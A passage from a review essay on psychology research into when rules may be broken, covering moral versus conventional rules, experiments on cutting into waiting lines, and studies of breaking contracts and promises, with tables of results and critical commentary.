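Social domain theorists can object to the measure, because Haidt and his colleagues didn't ask whether permission would make the acts acceptable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be bad for a foreign country to have such a custom. The first question doesn't separate moral from conventional rules, which is a serious problem for drawing conclusions about authority independence. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues addressed this problem in two studies (2016 and 2020), one in Mongolia and the other with Chinese participants. They used similar acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national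 flag, and asked whether anyone was harmed, along with questions close to Turiel's. Many acts that participants called harmless still produced the moral pattern.

Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2014) offered a different explanation for Haidt's results. Turiel's questions require people to imagine a society where everyone accepts the act, which some may find harder than others. The researchers gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how far people stop to check their first intuition. Those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. The researchers suggested that this could explain the class differences, but they didn't compare richer and poorer participants, so that part is speculation. Their result does show that an apparent moral conviction can come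 from not fully taking in the question.

### Spitting at the dinner table

Shaun Nichols, who later worked on the teacup experiments, proposed that people are less likely to think permission can lift a rule when breaking it provokes strong emotion. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), he tested this with disgusting breaches of etiquette. In one story, Bill spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. Nichols asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Participants answered more as they did about hitting than as they did about ordinary breaches of convention, although they justified their answers by saying that the act was disgusting. In a second experiment, people who were easily disgusted were less likely to think that the hosts' permission made such acts acceptable.

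Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) noticed that Nichols hadn't asked whether Bill's behavior affected anyone. When they repeated the experiment with this question, 71% of participants said that his behavior had a negative effect on the other guests. Those who saw harm were more likely to reject the hosts' permission. In a further experiment, participants filled in the disgust questionnaire two weeks before reading the stories, so that the stories couldn't influence their answers. This time, participants' ratings of harm predicted whether they thought the act would be wrong where social norms allowed it, but their sensitivity to disgust did not.

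This weakens Nichols's explanation considerably, but it doesn't prove that perceived harm causes people to reject permission. Someone who simply finds Bill's behavior unacceptable may, when asked, look for a victim and settle on the other guests.

### Sailors, soldiers and pupils

Haidt and Nichols looked for harmless acts that produce the moral pattern, whereas Kelly, Stich and colleagues, in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), looked for harmful acts that don't produce it. Kelly and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had nearly always used schoolyard harms, such as pulling hair, even with adult participants.

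The participants were 1,635 unpaid adults recruited online. Each person read one scenario, said whether the act was OK and how bad it was, and then answered the same questions about an altered version. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. One version is set 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, and the other is set on an American cargo ship in 2004. Many participants accepted the whipping on the old ship but not on the modern one.

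In six other pairs, Kelly and colleagues varied whether the act was prohibited. For example, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In one version, the law and her principal forbid spanking, and in the other, both allow it. The percentages of participants who said that each act was OK were:

| Act | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
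| Physically abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% | 49 |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% | 39 |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% | 38 |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% | 16 |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% | 10 |

Since each participant judged both versions, these figures give a minimum for how many people answered the two differently. Of the 91% who rejected the abuse of trainees when the Pentagon had forbidden it, more than half accepted it when the Pentagon had not. But in four of the six cases, including the abuse of prisoners, most people rejected the act even without a prohibition. The results refute the claim that harmful acts always produce the moral pattern, but they don't show that people generally let authorities decide whether harm is acceptable. The order of the two versions also affected answers in most of the scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear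 how to interpret this.

A social domain theorist could reply that the prohibited versions contain two offenses. A teacher who spanks a boy against her principal's orders both hurts him and disobeys her principal. Some participants may have objected only to the disobedience and never thought spanking itself was morally wrong. Permission may also change what people assume about the act. In the trainee scenario, participants were told that most people in the military believe mock interrogations help prepare soldiers for what they may face, so they may have thought that the trainees benefited or had accepted the treatment when they joined. This explains the figures for trainees better than the smaller change for prisoners, whom nobody would expect to agree to abuse.

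Some of the same researchers continued the argument in a study of seven societies led by Daniel Fessler and Clark Barrett (2015). They found that people judged harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa replied in *When Injustice Is at Stake, Moral Judgements Are Not Parochial* (2016) that injustice is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved. If Piazza and Sousa are right, Turiel's theory survives in a narrower form, in which people reject an authority's permission for unjust harm but may accept it for harm they consider fair. This version is harder to test, because permission can itself affect whether harm seems fair.

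### Psychopathic offenders

The interview also seemed to identify people who lack an ordinary understanding of morality. James Blair (1995) gave a version of it to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all imprisoned for murder or manslaughter. The other offenders distinguished moral from conventional breaches much as most adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated both the same way. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really make moral judgments. Neil Levy argued that, for a psychopath, hurting someone is wrong only because it is against the rules, and that psychopaths are therefore less responsible for what they do, or perhaps not responsible at all.

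Blair's study was a small basis for such a large conclusion. Prisoners also have reason to give answers that make them look good, such as that every breach is wrong whatever the authorities allow. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) therefore tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version of the task, which makes this harder to do, and focused on authority independence. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished the two kinds of breach. A later review by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2013) covered this task and five others, and tentatively concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments are subtle.

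The study by Aharoni and colleagues deserves more weight because it was larger and had the better safeguard. If its conclusion is right, a person can know that permission wouldn't make hitting acceptable and still hit people.

### A sharp divide or a matter of degree

If moral and conventional rules were sharply divided, people in Turiel's interview who say no authority can permit an act should also condemn it in other places. Often they do, but Kelly and colleagues list several studies in which they do not. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States thought that no authority could lift certain religious rules, but did not apply all of these rules to everyone. Nichols's college students said much the same about disgusting table manners. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, children gave mostly moral answers about every breach the researcher asked about, including calling a teacher by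 his first name. *Pre and Elementary-School Children's Conceptions of Moral and Conventional Rules* tested 72 children with two moral and two conventional stories and found no clear distinction between their responses to the two kinds.

Part of the usual difference may also come from comparing serious moral breaches with trivial conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker (2002), who chose breaches that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish between the two kinds, and tended to find the conventional rules more binding. This result comes from one conference paper and needs more support before it can count against decades of interviews.

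Recent work suggests that young children judge unfairness more harshly when the harm is visible. *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) describes two studies from Michigan State University in which four-year-olds rated how serious different breaches were. They rated giving someone less than others about as serious as a social breach such as breaking a dress code. When the researchers added that the child who got less was sad, they rated it as serious as a moral breach. Adults rated unfairness like a social breach either way. Because the studies measured seriousness, they don't show whether a teacher could make unequal sharing acceptable, but they make it doubtful that young children automatically put unfairness in the same category as hitting.

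The central finding about hitting has held up better. According to a recent review in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even if adults have permitted it. The review cites a 2026 cross-cultural study by Yazdi and colleagues for the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but adds that children in different cultures disagree about using force to defend one's honor or when an authority orders it. Culture therefore seems to affect how much violence an authority can permit, even though the rule against violence is the best example of a moral rule.

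On balance, the evidence suggests that authority's power to lift a rule is a matter of degree, at least across acts and groups. Permission leads almost everyone to accept chewing gum in class, some people to accept spanking, and very few to accept the abuse of prisoners. An individual might still draw a sharp line between rules that authority can lift and rules it can't, but in a different place from other people. The percentages in the table can't rule this out, because each participant judged only one kind of act.

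The philosopher David Sackris goes further in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, drawing on recent work that has led many researchers to doubt that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment. Someone studying exceptions can still ask whether a teacher's permission makes spanking acceptable without first deciding whether the rule against spanking is moral or conventional.

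## Cutting in line, from the 1980s

A teacher can suspend the rule against chewing gum, but most waiting lines have nobody in charge, so the people already waiting have to decide whether to object when someone cuts in. Psychologists first studied the rule against cutting in line by cutting into real lines and recording what happened. Later they described people with various reasons for cutting in and asked participants which of them could go ahead.

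### Intruders in New York

In the spring of 1978, graduate students of the psychologist Stanley Milgram cut into 129 lines in New York City. Milgram and three of the students published the results in 1986 as *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines*. *Investigating Human Interaction through Mathematical Analysis* (Brintzenhofe, 2023) revisits the surviving records, which cover 17 places where lines regularly formed, including railroad ticket counters and off-track betting offices.

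In each trial, one or two intruders entered the line. The next person behind them was either an ordinary customer or the first of one or two "buffers", confederates of the researchers who waited in line and did nothing about the intrusion. Gestures, muttered comments, direct complaints and physical action to get the intruder out all counted as objections. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the first ordinary customer behind the intrusion objected.

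| | No buffer | One buffer | Two buffers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One intruder | 36% | 17% | 0% |
| Two intruders | 87% | 20% | 15% |

Of the 22 people who had a lone intruder step in directly ahead of them, 14 did nothing, even though cutting in line plainly breaks a well-known rule.

Customers standing behind a buffer were much less likely to object than those directly behind the intruder, even though the intruder delayed both equally. Milgram and his colleagues concluded that the delay could not be the only reason people objected ("cost alone cannot account for all our results"). Perhaps people think that objecting is the job of whoever is directly behind the intruder. Or they may take the buffer's silence to mean that he knows the intruder and agreed to let him in.

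The person just ahead of the intruder objected in 14% of the trials, despite losing no time. In surveys, U2 fans waiting in line for concerts said they would be equally upset whether someone pushed in ahead of them or behind them, according to the British Psychological Society. The researchers who ran the surveys did not think this was pure moral outrage, because any threat to the order of the line might end in chaos, and then a fan near the front could lose her place too.

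The effect of a second intruder is harder to interpret. Two intruders cause twice the delay, and without buffers, objections rose from 36% to 87%. But Brintzenhofe points out that 18 of the 23 trials with two intruders and no buffer took place at a Grand Central ticket counter, where people had trains to catch. The trials with one intruder were spread over eight places, and in nearly half of them people were probably in less of a hurry, so some of the increase in objections may be due to people hurrying to catch trains.

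### A friend who is already in line

Bernd Schmitt, Laurette Dubé and France Leclerc (1992) avoided this problem in *Intrusions Into Waiting Lines* by running all 120 trials of their field experiment at the Grand Central ticket counter. One confederate was already standing in line. A second then stepped in behind the first, acting as either a stranger or a friend. The researchers watched the next person in line, who was either last or had two more confederates behind them.

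When the intruder was a stranger, 37% of those at the end of the line reacted, compared with 60% of those who had two people behind them. When the intruder acted as a friend, the figures were 10% and 13%.

The friend delayed the line as much as the stranger did, so the delay can't explain the difference. An apparent reason to be there made the intrusion far more acceptable, or at least far less worth objecting to. Onlookers may have thought that the first confederate had been saving a place, in which case the friend broke no rule. They may also have been reluctant to confront two people instead of one.

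Delay also can't explain the effect of the two people at the back, since the person being watched lost the same amount of time with or without them. Schmitt and his colleagues described the effect as social obligation, in which someone with others behind him may feel that he should object on their behalf. He may also expect them to back him up. Each of the four conditions had only 30 trials, so the difference in reactions to the friend, 3 people against 4, is too small to interpret.

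### Giving a reason or offering money

The intruders in these experiments gave no reason for cutting in. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978), tested what happens when a stranger asks to go first and gives a reason. The researchers approached people who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either a real one (the stranger was in a rush) or an empty one (the stranger had to make copies).

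When the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason, and 93% when given the empty one. When the stranger had more pages, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%, so the empty reason no longer helped once the favor was large. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people often respond to small requests without thinking about them, so anything phrased as a reason is enough.

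This fits the idea that people save thinking for cases where it matters, but the evidence that they think more about large favors is weak. Each group asked for a large favor had about 25 people, and only about four more people agreed when given a real reason than when given an empty one. People may also have agreed to small favors out of politeness, even though they noticed that the reason was silly.

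*Cutting in Line*, a game-theoretic study of queues, observes that people who try to cut the line in a bank usually say they are in a hurry. Anyone can say this, but an offer of money is harder to fake. Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested such offers in *A Market for Time* (2006), in which his confederates offered people in lines cash to let them go ahead. Larger offers persuaded more people, but most of those who agreed refused the money.

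Someone selling his place would have taken the money. A better explanation is that a large offer convinces people that the stranger really needs to go first, and they want to help but think it wrong to profit from someone else's need. The sale would also be unfair to everyone further back, who would wait longer and get nothing. But they lose just as much when the stranger gets in for free, so people who were thinking about them should have hesitated to allow that too.

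### From objecting to judging

Objections are only indirect evidence of whether people think cutting in line is permissible. People may think an intruder is behaving badly but say nothing to avoid a fight with a stranger, and people who are about to miss a train may snap at someone who has an excellent reason for cutting in.

At Grand Central, only 7 of 60 people reacted when the intruder acted as a friend of someone ahead of them. But when Awad and colleagues asked about someone at the back of a bathroom line who has a friend at the front, only 27% said it was OK for that person to cut in. The lines and the participants were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it seems likely that many of the people who kept quiet at Grand Central did not approve.

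Vignettes remove the risk of a confrontation and let researchers test many more reasons for cutting in line than anyone could act out at a ticket counter. Awad and colleagues used vignettes in their study with the dropped spoon. The 301 participants who passed the attention checks each imagined a line at a deli (12 scenarios), for a single-occupancy bathroom (7) or at airport security (6).

According to a 2025 summary by Awad and colleagues, the scenarios differed in how long the person would delay the line, how much that person would gain, how much the people waiting would gain, and how likely the situation was to arise. Participants said yes or no to each request. They also used a scale from −50 (worse off) to +50 (better off) to rate how cutting in would affect the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. To cover universalization, which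 means asking what would happen if everyone in the same situation felt free to do the same, participants rated how people coming to the deli would fare "if everyone who was in this situation cut in line". Finally, they rated how likely the situation was on any given day.

The preprint reports each scenario's average answer separately for participants who judged first and those who rated first. The approval rates below combine the two groups and cover 13 of the 25 scenarios. The third column shows whether the researchers counted the person as wanting the line's main service (buying something at the deli, using the toilet, or going through security).

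| Line | Person who wants to go first | Wants main service | Said it was OK |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Deli | Diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Deli | Repair technician with questions about the oven | No | 88% |
| Deli | Customer who dropped his soup spoon | No | 85% |
| Deli | Customer who wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Deli | Customer who is extremely hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | Yes | 31% |
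| Deli | Customer with questions about a catering order for next week | No | 31% |
| Deli | Customer who wants to buy another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Deli | Customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Bathroom | Person who is about to throw up | Yes | 86% |
| Bathroom | Friend of someone at the front | Yes | 27% |
| Bathroom | Person who needs to use the bathroom | Yes | 25% |
| Airport | Passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
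| Airport | Passenger whose flight leaves in 3 hours | Yes | 19% |

### What makes a reason good enough

The two airport passengers ask for the same thing and would delay the line equally, but the share of participants who would let the first one through is 40 percentage points higher. The first passenger stands to lose more by waiting. At the deli, the diabetic customer and the customer who has been fasting both want food quickly, but participants accepted only the diabetic customer's reason as good enough. Extreme hunger after a colonoscopy fast is unpleasant but not dangerous, and another ten minutes won't change much.

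Besides need, it seems to matter who benefits. The oven technician and the catering customer both have "a series of questions" for the cashier, and neither has waited or is in any danger. But a working oven is good for the deli and presumably for the people in line, whereas the customer is taking up their time for his own benefit, over an order he won't pick up until next week. Participants were nearly three times as likely to accept the technician cutting in line as the customer.

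The customers who want a spoon, water or a soda are all already eating lunch and have waited in line once, but participants didn't think this entitled them to cut the line for anything they liked. Participants were much more willing to let a customer cut to replace a spoon than to refill a glass of water, perhaps because he can't eat the soup he paid for without a spoon. They were even less willing to let him cut for a soda, although Awad and colleagues suggest that serving one might take no longer than serving water. A soda is a new purchase, and the line is for new purchases. Even so, participants were slightly more willing to let him cut for a soda than to let someone who had just walked in cut for a sandwich.

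### Why a simple rule does not fit

If participants had all followed the rule "never cut", they would have rejected every request. Approval actually ranged from 19% to 89%.

A more flexible rule would be "cut only if you do not want the main service". This explains the spoon and the sandwich, but it gets other cases wrong. The diabetic customer and the person about to throw up both want the main service, but nearly everyone would let them go first. The catering customer doesn't want to buy anything that day, but most participants would make him wait. The rule also can't explain why the spoon and the water got such different answers, since neither customer wants the main service.

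Someone who thinks people follow rules could argue that they might also have learned a list of exceptions: medical emergencies go first, staff may do their jobs, and a customer may come back for something missing from his order. Such a list would fit most of the judgments in the table. Awad and colleagues doubt that people rely on a list, because people can judge cases they have never seen. But dropped spoons and late passengers are familiar, and participants could have remembered how people usually treat them. The fantastical stories of Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues are a better test of whether people rely on a list.

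Alternatively, each participant may have applied a different strict rule. Researchers could test this using the individual answers in the data Awad and colleagues published, because every participant judged all the scenarios for one line. If everyone ranked the deli requests in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, practically nobody would accept the water and refuse the spoon. If many people did, participants must disagree about more than how strict to be.

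The averages in the preprint match whole numbers of people only if about 400 participants are included, rather than the 301 who passed the attention checks. If the quarter who failed answered at random, they would account for about 16 refusals among the 131 answers about the diabetic customer at the deli. There were 15, so attentive participants may have been almost unanimous that he could go first. Random answers would not explain most of the 58 refusals in the water case. Removing 16 refusals and 16 approvals would still leave about 42% of the remaining participants against.

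### "What if everyone did that?"

Awad and colleagues investigated the thinking behind these answers. Of all the ratings, universalization correlated most strongly with the judgments. The worse participants thought things would be if everyone in that situation cut in, the more likely they were to say that cutting in was not OK.

This correlation is negative apparently because the data count "not OK" as 1 and "OK" as 0. Awad and colleagues report that all the ratings correlated negatively with the judgment, and explain that approval falls as the effects get worse. With this coding, their explanation is right, because higher ratings mean that people are better off. The journal version, published in July 2024, describes the reverse coding, which should make the correlations positive. But the preprint's averages are about 0.8 for the sandwich and 0.1 for the diabetic customer, which makes sense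 if higher numbers mean "not OK".

One would expect this correlation if people ask themselves what would happen if everyone did the same. But it could also appear if they don't, because a participant who has already decided that the man with the soda is being rude may base the rating on that judgment and say that it would be terrible if everybody behaved like him.

Rating the effects first made no statistically significant difference to the judgments in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that participants already considered the effects when making their judgments, so the extra questions added nothing new. That is possible, but participants would also have answered this way if they had never considered the effects and did not care about them. And with about 65 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. For the catering customer, 76% of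 those who judged first said no, compared with 62% of those who rated the effects first.

Universalization is also hard to separate from ordinary harm in these data. Participants rated how much worse off people would be if many people cut in, and anyone who thinks one person cutting in does a lot of harm will probably think many people doing it would be worse. On an outcome-based account, the rating could simply be a better measure of total harm. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to hold the harm of the single act constant and vary only how many others would want to do the same.

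Awad and colleagues found little connection between how much participants thought the person cutting in would gain and whether they approved, and concluded that participants were thinking about what others would lose. This seems to contradict the table, where the passenger with 20 minutes left got far more approval than the one with three hours, since the main difference between them is how much they would gain. The discrepancy probably arises because the researchers compared participants who had read the same scenario, testing whether those who saw a larger gain were more likely to approve. If nearly everyone agrees that a diabetic customer needs sugar, small differences in their ratings won't predict much, even though his need may be why they all let him through.

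Judgments at the airport also differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign that people sometimes judge by the place alone, without working out the effects. But the comparison used a different set of four reasons for each place, so people may be stricter about airports, or the reasons given there may have been weaker.

The field experiments all took place in New York, and Awad and colleagues collected no information about who their participants were. Answers about the friend and the sandwich might be quite different in places where people are used to saving places for relatives, or to crowding around a counter without forming a line.

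## Broken promises and contracts, from the 2000s

A promise differs from a rule about waiting in line because the person who makes it takes on the obligation voluntarily and owes it to a particular person, who can release them from it. Since the 2000s, researchers in law, psychology and economics have studied when people think it is acceptable to break a promise. They have often used contracts, because it is easy to state each side's possible gains and losses in money.

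### Efficient breach

Suppose a seller agrees to sell some goods for $100. Before he delivers them, a second buyer offers $180. The first buyer could get the same goods elsewhere for $130, so losing the deal would cost her $30. If the seller accepts the new offer and pays her the $30, he ends up with $150 instead of $100. The first buyer still spends only $100 overall, the second buyer gets the goods, and nobody is worse off.

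Lawyers call the $30 "expectation damages", the amount that puts the buyer where she would have been if the seller had kept the contract. American and English courts usually award this money rather than order the seller to deliver. A seller who cares only about money will therefore break the contract whenever another buyer offers more than $130. Economists call such a breach efficient because the goods go to whoever will pay most.

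Katz, in *Virtue Ethics and Efficient Breach*, calls efficient breach probably the most influential concept in the economic analysis of contract law, and certainly the most controversial. The best-known objection is that a seller who breaks a contract so he can sell the goods to someone else wrongs the first buyer even if he pays her damages, because she has a right to the goods themselves. Katz thinks this objection is misplaced. People who judge by outcomes alone should approve of the second sale, while those who think of promising as Rawls did should not accept "it was best on the whole" as a defense.

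### What the parties would have agreed to

In *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2005) defends many breaches without appealing to the total benefit. He starts from the fact that contracts leave out most possibilities. In his example, a man agrees to clear snow from a driveway. The job normally costs him $50 and is worth $200 to the owner, so a price of $100 suits them both. Then someone steals his equipment, a possibility the contract doesn't mention, and renting more would cost $500.

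Shavell asks what the two would have agreed to if they had discussed it. The owner would have paid at most $200 for a promise to clear the snow even after a theft, and the man would have wanted at least $500, so they would have agreed to excuse him. If breaking the contract means paying the owner the full $200 in damages, the man will break it only when the job would cost him more than $200, which is exactly when they would have excused him. Shavell concludes that breaking a contract and paying full damages is not immoral in cases the contract did not address.

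The argument fails if the damages are only $125, because the man will then also break the contract when the job costs $150, although both parties would have wanted him to do the job. Shavell believes that real damages are usually too low, because courts are reluctant to compensate losses that are hard to measure or foresee, and small losses are not worth a lawsuit. He also limits the argument to contracts for making something or providing a service. It fits the seller with the $180 offer less well if he already has the goods, since the first buyer might have insisted on delivery so that she could resell them for $180 herself.

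Shavell then asked 41 people about a renovator who had agreed to redo a kitchen but would lose money on the job because equipment prices had risen sharply. They rated breaking the contract on a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical), with 3 as neutral.

| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| The renovator would lose money on the job | 2.41 |
| If they had discussed a large cost increase, the two would have agreed to cancel | 3.0 |
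| If they had discussed it, they would have kept the contract in force | 1.56 |
| The renovator compensates the homeowner for all losses | 3.56 |

Participants clearly cared what the two would have agreed to, since 31 of the 41 lowered their rating between the second and third versions. But compensation improved the ratings more than agreement did, which is a problem for Shavell's account. On that account, a willingness to pay full damages excuses the renovator only because it is a sign that the two would have agreed to cancel, so it shouldn't improve ratings more than telling participants outright that they would have. People may simply care that the homeowner doesn't lose out.

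The survey was small. Everyone answered all four questions, which emphasized the changed assumption, so participants could easily see what Shavell was varying. The renovator is also a sympathetic case, because he is trying to avoid a loss and has no better offer.

*Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, a later and more systematic study, supports the point about compensation. Most participants called a breach "not immoral" if the victim received full compensation, regardless of the circumstances or motive. They objected when the breach was unfair and only the person who broke the contract profited. By this standard, most people would accept the $180 sale as long as the first buyer gets her $30.

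### Greed and fear

Other results suggest that lay people think much less like economists. In the first study of *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) gave participants online questionnaires about a contractor who broke a contract either to make more money or to avoid losing money. Economists treat missing out on $1,000 and losing $1,000 as the same cost, but participants were more punitive towards the contractor who wanted to make more.

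Another of their studies compared a broken contract with an accident that caused the same loss. In one example, described in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, a contractor abandons a job refinishing a floor because someone else has offered him more. In the other version, he can't get into the house because a careless neighbor has caused a gas leak. Participants made the contractor who quit pay more than the neighbor. Wilkinson-Ryan argues that people see a special harm in breaking a promise, separate from the unfinished floor. But only the contractor acted on purpose, so participants may have been punishing the intention. A neighbor who caused the leak deliberately would have been a better comparison.

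*Breach Is for Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) proposed that people often see a breach of contract as one side exploiting the other's cooperation. This would explain why breaching to take a better offer looks worse than breaching to avoid a loss.

These results may not conflict with the finding that most people don't mind a compensated breach, because participants answered different questions. Those who set damages decide how much the contractor should pay and may add something to punish bad behavior, whereas those who read that he has already paid in full judge whether the breach is still wrong. Since damages can include punishment, they are only an indirect measure of whether people think breaking the contract was permissible.

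### Naming the price in advance

A liquidated-damages clause sets out in a contract what either side must pay for breaking it. *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2010) asked participants for the smallest profit that would persuade them to break a hypothetical contract. Some read a contract with such a clause, while others read the same scenario except that "the law of contracts" would determine the damages. Participants who read the clause were willing to break the contract for a smaller profit.

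Wilkinson-Ryan thinks the clause changes what people take the promise to be. A seller who promises to deliver breaks his word if he sells to someone else, but if he promises to deliver or pay $30, paying is one of the two things he said he would do. Participants may therefore think he has not broken the promise, much as the customer who wants a spoon may not be breaking the rule about the line.

Certainty could also explain some of the difference. A participant who reads that the law will determine the damages may imagine lawyers, delays and a larger bill than the clause would have set. *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2012), a review of earlier studies, concluded that most people don't know the default rules of contract law and assume that the rules match their own moral intuitions. *Expecting Specific Performance* (Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell, 2023) found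 that ordinary people expect courts to order exactly what the contract promised, even for deals where the law traditionally offers only money. Fewer expected this after a brief mention that courts sometimes award damages. People may therefore object to breaking contracts partly because they misunderstand what signing one commits a person to.

The law's permission to break a contract seems to matter less to people than a clause both sides have agreed on. In a questionnaire in *Demand for Breach* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014), participants imagined that they had signed a contract to buy a used car for $10,000 and then saw a nearly identical one for less. Some read that state law gave them 24 hours to cancel for free. Only 29% of them would have canceled to save $100, and 18% would not have canceled even to save $2,000. Saving $100 may not be worth a trip to another dealer, but saving $2,000 surely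 is, so at least some people felt bound by a contract that the law let them cancel.

### When circumstances change

A promise can become impossible to keep, or much harder than anyone expected. It can also become pointless, as when someone has promised to water a neighbor's garden and it rains all week.

Courts have separate doctrines for some of these cases. Under the doctrine of impossibility, an English court in 1863 excused the owners of a music hall that burned down before the concerts they had agreed to host. Frustration of purpose covers contracts that people could still carry out but that no longer serve their purpose. In 1903, a court excused a man from paying the rest of the rent on rooms he had taken to watch a coronation procession, because the procession did not take place. American courts also recognize impracticability, which applies when keeping a contract has become extremely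 burdensome, though an ordinary rise in costs is seldom enough.

Mittlaender, in *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, argues that these doctrines reflect how people judge breaches. Courts may release someone who would otherwise suffer exceptionally high losses, but not someone who wants to profit from another deal. This fits Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron's finding that people were lenient towards contractors who breached to avoid a loss. Shavell's participants were perhaps stricter than this comparison suggests, since they still leaned towards calling the renovator's breach unethical when they knew only that he would lose money. But a court might not release him because of a sharp rise in equipment prices either.

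There is little evidence here on how lay people judge broken promises, and most of it concerns promises that have become expensive to keep. Shavell's data come from 41 people. In the case where a gas leak made it impossible for the contractor to refinish the floor, participants decided what the neighbor should pay, not whether the contractor had done anything wrong. Neither result shows how people judge a promise that has become pointless. They might say that someone who promised to water a garden need not do so if it is already wet, or they might expect that person to phone first.

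A phone call matters because the neighbor can release the person who made the promise, whereas a teacher can't do so by saying that nobody needs to keep promises today. In Shavell's snow example, the man could offer the owner money to release him. Many experiments leave this option out and make participants choose between keeping the promise and breaking it. Wilkinson-Ryan deliberately left it out of *Demand for Breach*, and calls renegotiation a crucial but separate question.

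The remaining study by Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron provides the closest evidence on release from a promise. Participants were less punitive when a contractor asked to negotiate damages before breaking the contract than when he had already broken it. This may be only because he had not yet done anything wrong. But asking first also treats the other person as having a say, and people may be angry about broken promises partly because nobody asked them.

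### Turning down money to keep a promise

*Demand for Breach* also includes a laboratory game in which keeping a promise costs people real money. The sender starts with $6. The receiver can promise to return $6 if the sender passes them $4, which the experimenter triples to $12. If both keep to the deal, the receiver ends up with $6 and the sender with $8, including the $2 the sender kept at the start.

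After the sender passed the money, the receiver learned that they could also earn money by doing a simple vowel-counting task. Taking part cost $10, which left the receiver only $2 to return. Receivers said for which payouts they would take part, and one of their answers then took effect. Of the 45 pairs, 43 made a deal.

| Extra profit from breaking the deal | Receivers willing to break it (out of 43) |
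|---:|---:|
| $5 | 8 |
| $7 | 13 |
| $10 | 18 |
| $12 | 22 |
| $18 | 28 |
| $24 | 31 |

All 8 receivers who would break the deal for $5 said afterwards that they had never intended to keep it. Of the other 35, 12 refused to break it even for $24, although they had come for a half-hour task that guaranteed them a minimum of $5. Most people therefore treated the promise as a reason that enough money could outweigh, as the constraint view allows. The game doesn't quite test efficient breach, though, because receivers could not compensate the sender, who got back $4 less than promised.

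Receivers also rated their agreement with three reasons why taking the task would be immoral, from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). The average ratings were 5.58 for going back on one's word, 5.07 for leaving the sender with less than expected, and 4.74 for failing to repay the sender's generosity. People who had just turned down money may have favored the most flattering explanation, so these ratings are weak evidence of why they turned it down.

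### Keeping one's word or meeting expectations

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg showed that people behaved more generously in an experimental game if they could send a message first, which many used to make a promise. They explained this by guilt aversion. People dislike giving others less than they think those others expect, and a promise raises expectations. But people might also dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Because a promise normally involves both motives, researchers can't tell from its effect alone which one matters.

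Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separates concern for other people's expectations from concern for keeping one's own word. Suppose Anna promises Ben in a chat that she will be generous if she gets to divide the money, and Clara makes David the same promise. The computer then sometimes swaps partners, so Anna decides how much David gets. Anna knows about the swap and can read what Clara promised. David doesn't know, so he still expects a generous share. If Anna cares only about expectations, she should treat David as well as she would have treated Ben. If she cares about keeping her own word, she has less reason to be generous, because she never promised David anything.

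People in Anna's position were less generous after a swap, even though they thought their new partners expected about as much. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. This is good evidence against the idea that promises work only by raising expectations. Expectations may still matter, though, since Anna may feel responsible for hopes she raised herself but not for hopes Clara raised.

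Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer tested this possibility in *Promises and Expectations* (2017) by varying what people expected from a partner who had made them a promise. A chance device affected whether the partner would be able to keep the promise, so people had less reason to count on the money when the device was less reliable. Partners who turned out to be able to keep their promises were more generous to people who had been able to expect more. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that people feel guilty about disappointing an expectation if their own promise created it, which would also explain why Anna is less generous to David than to Ben.

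If they are right, a damages clause could make a contract easier to break, because the seller has not promised to deliver no matter what and the buyer has less reason to count on delivery.

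## Children and the exceptions to rules, from the 2000s

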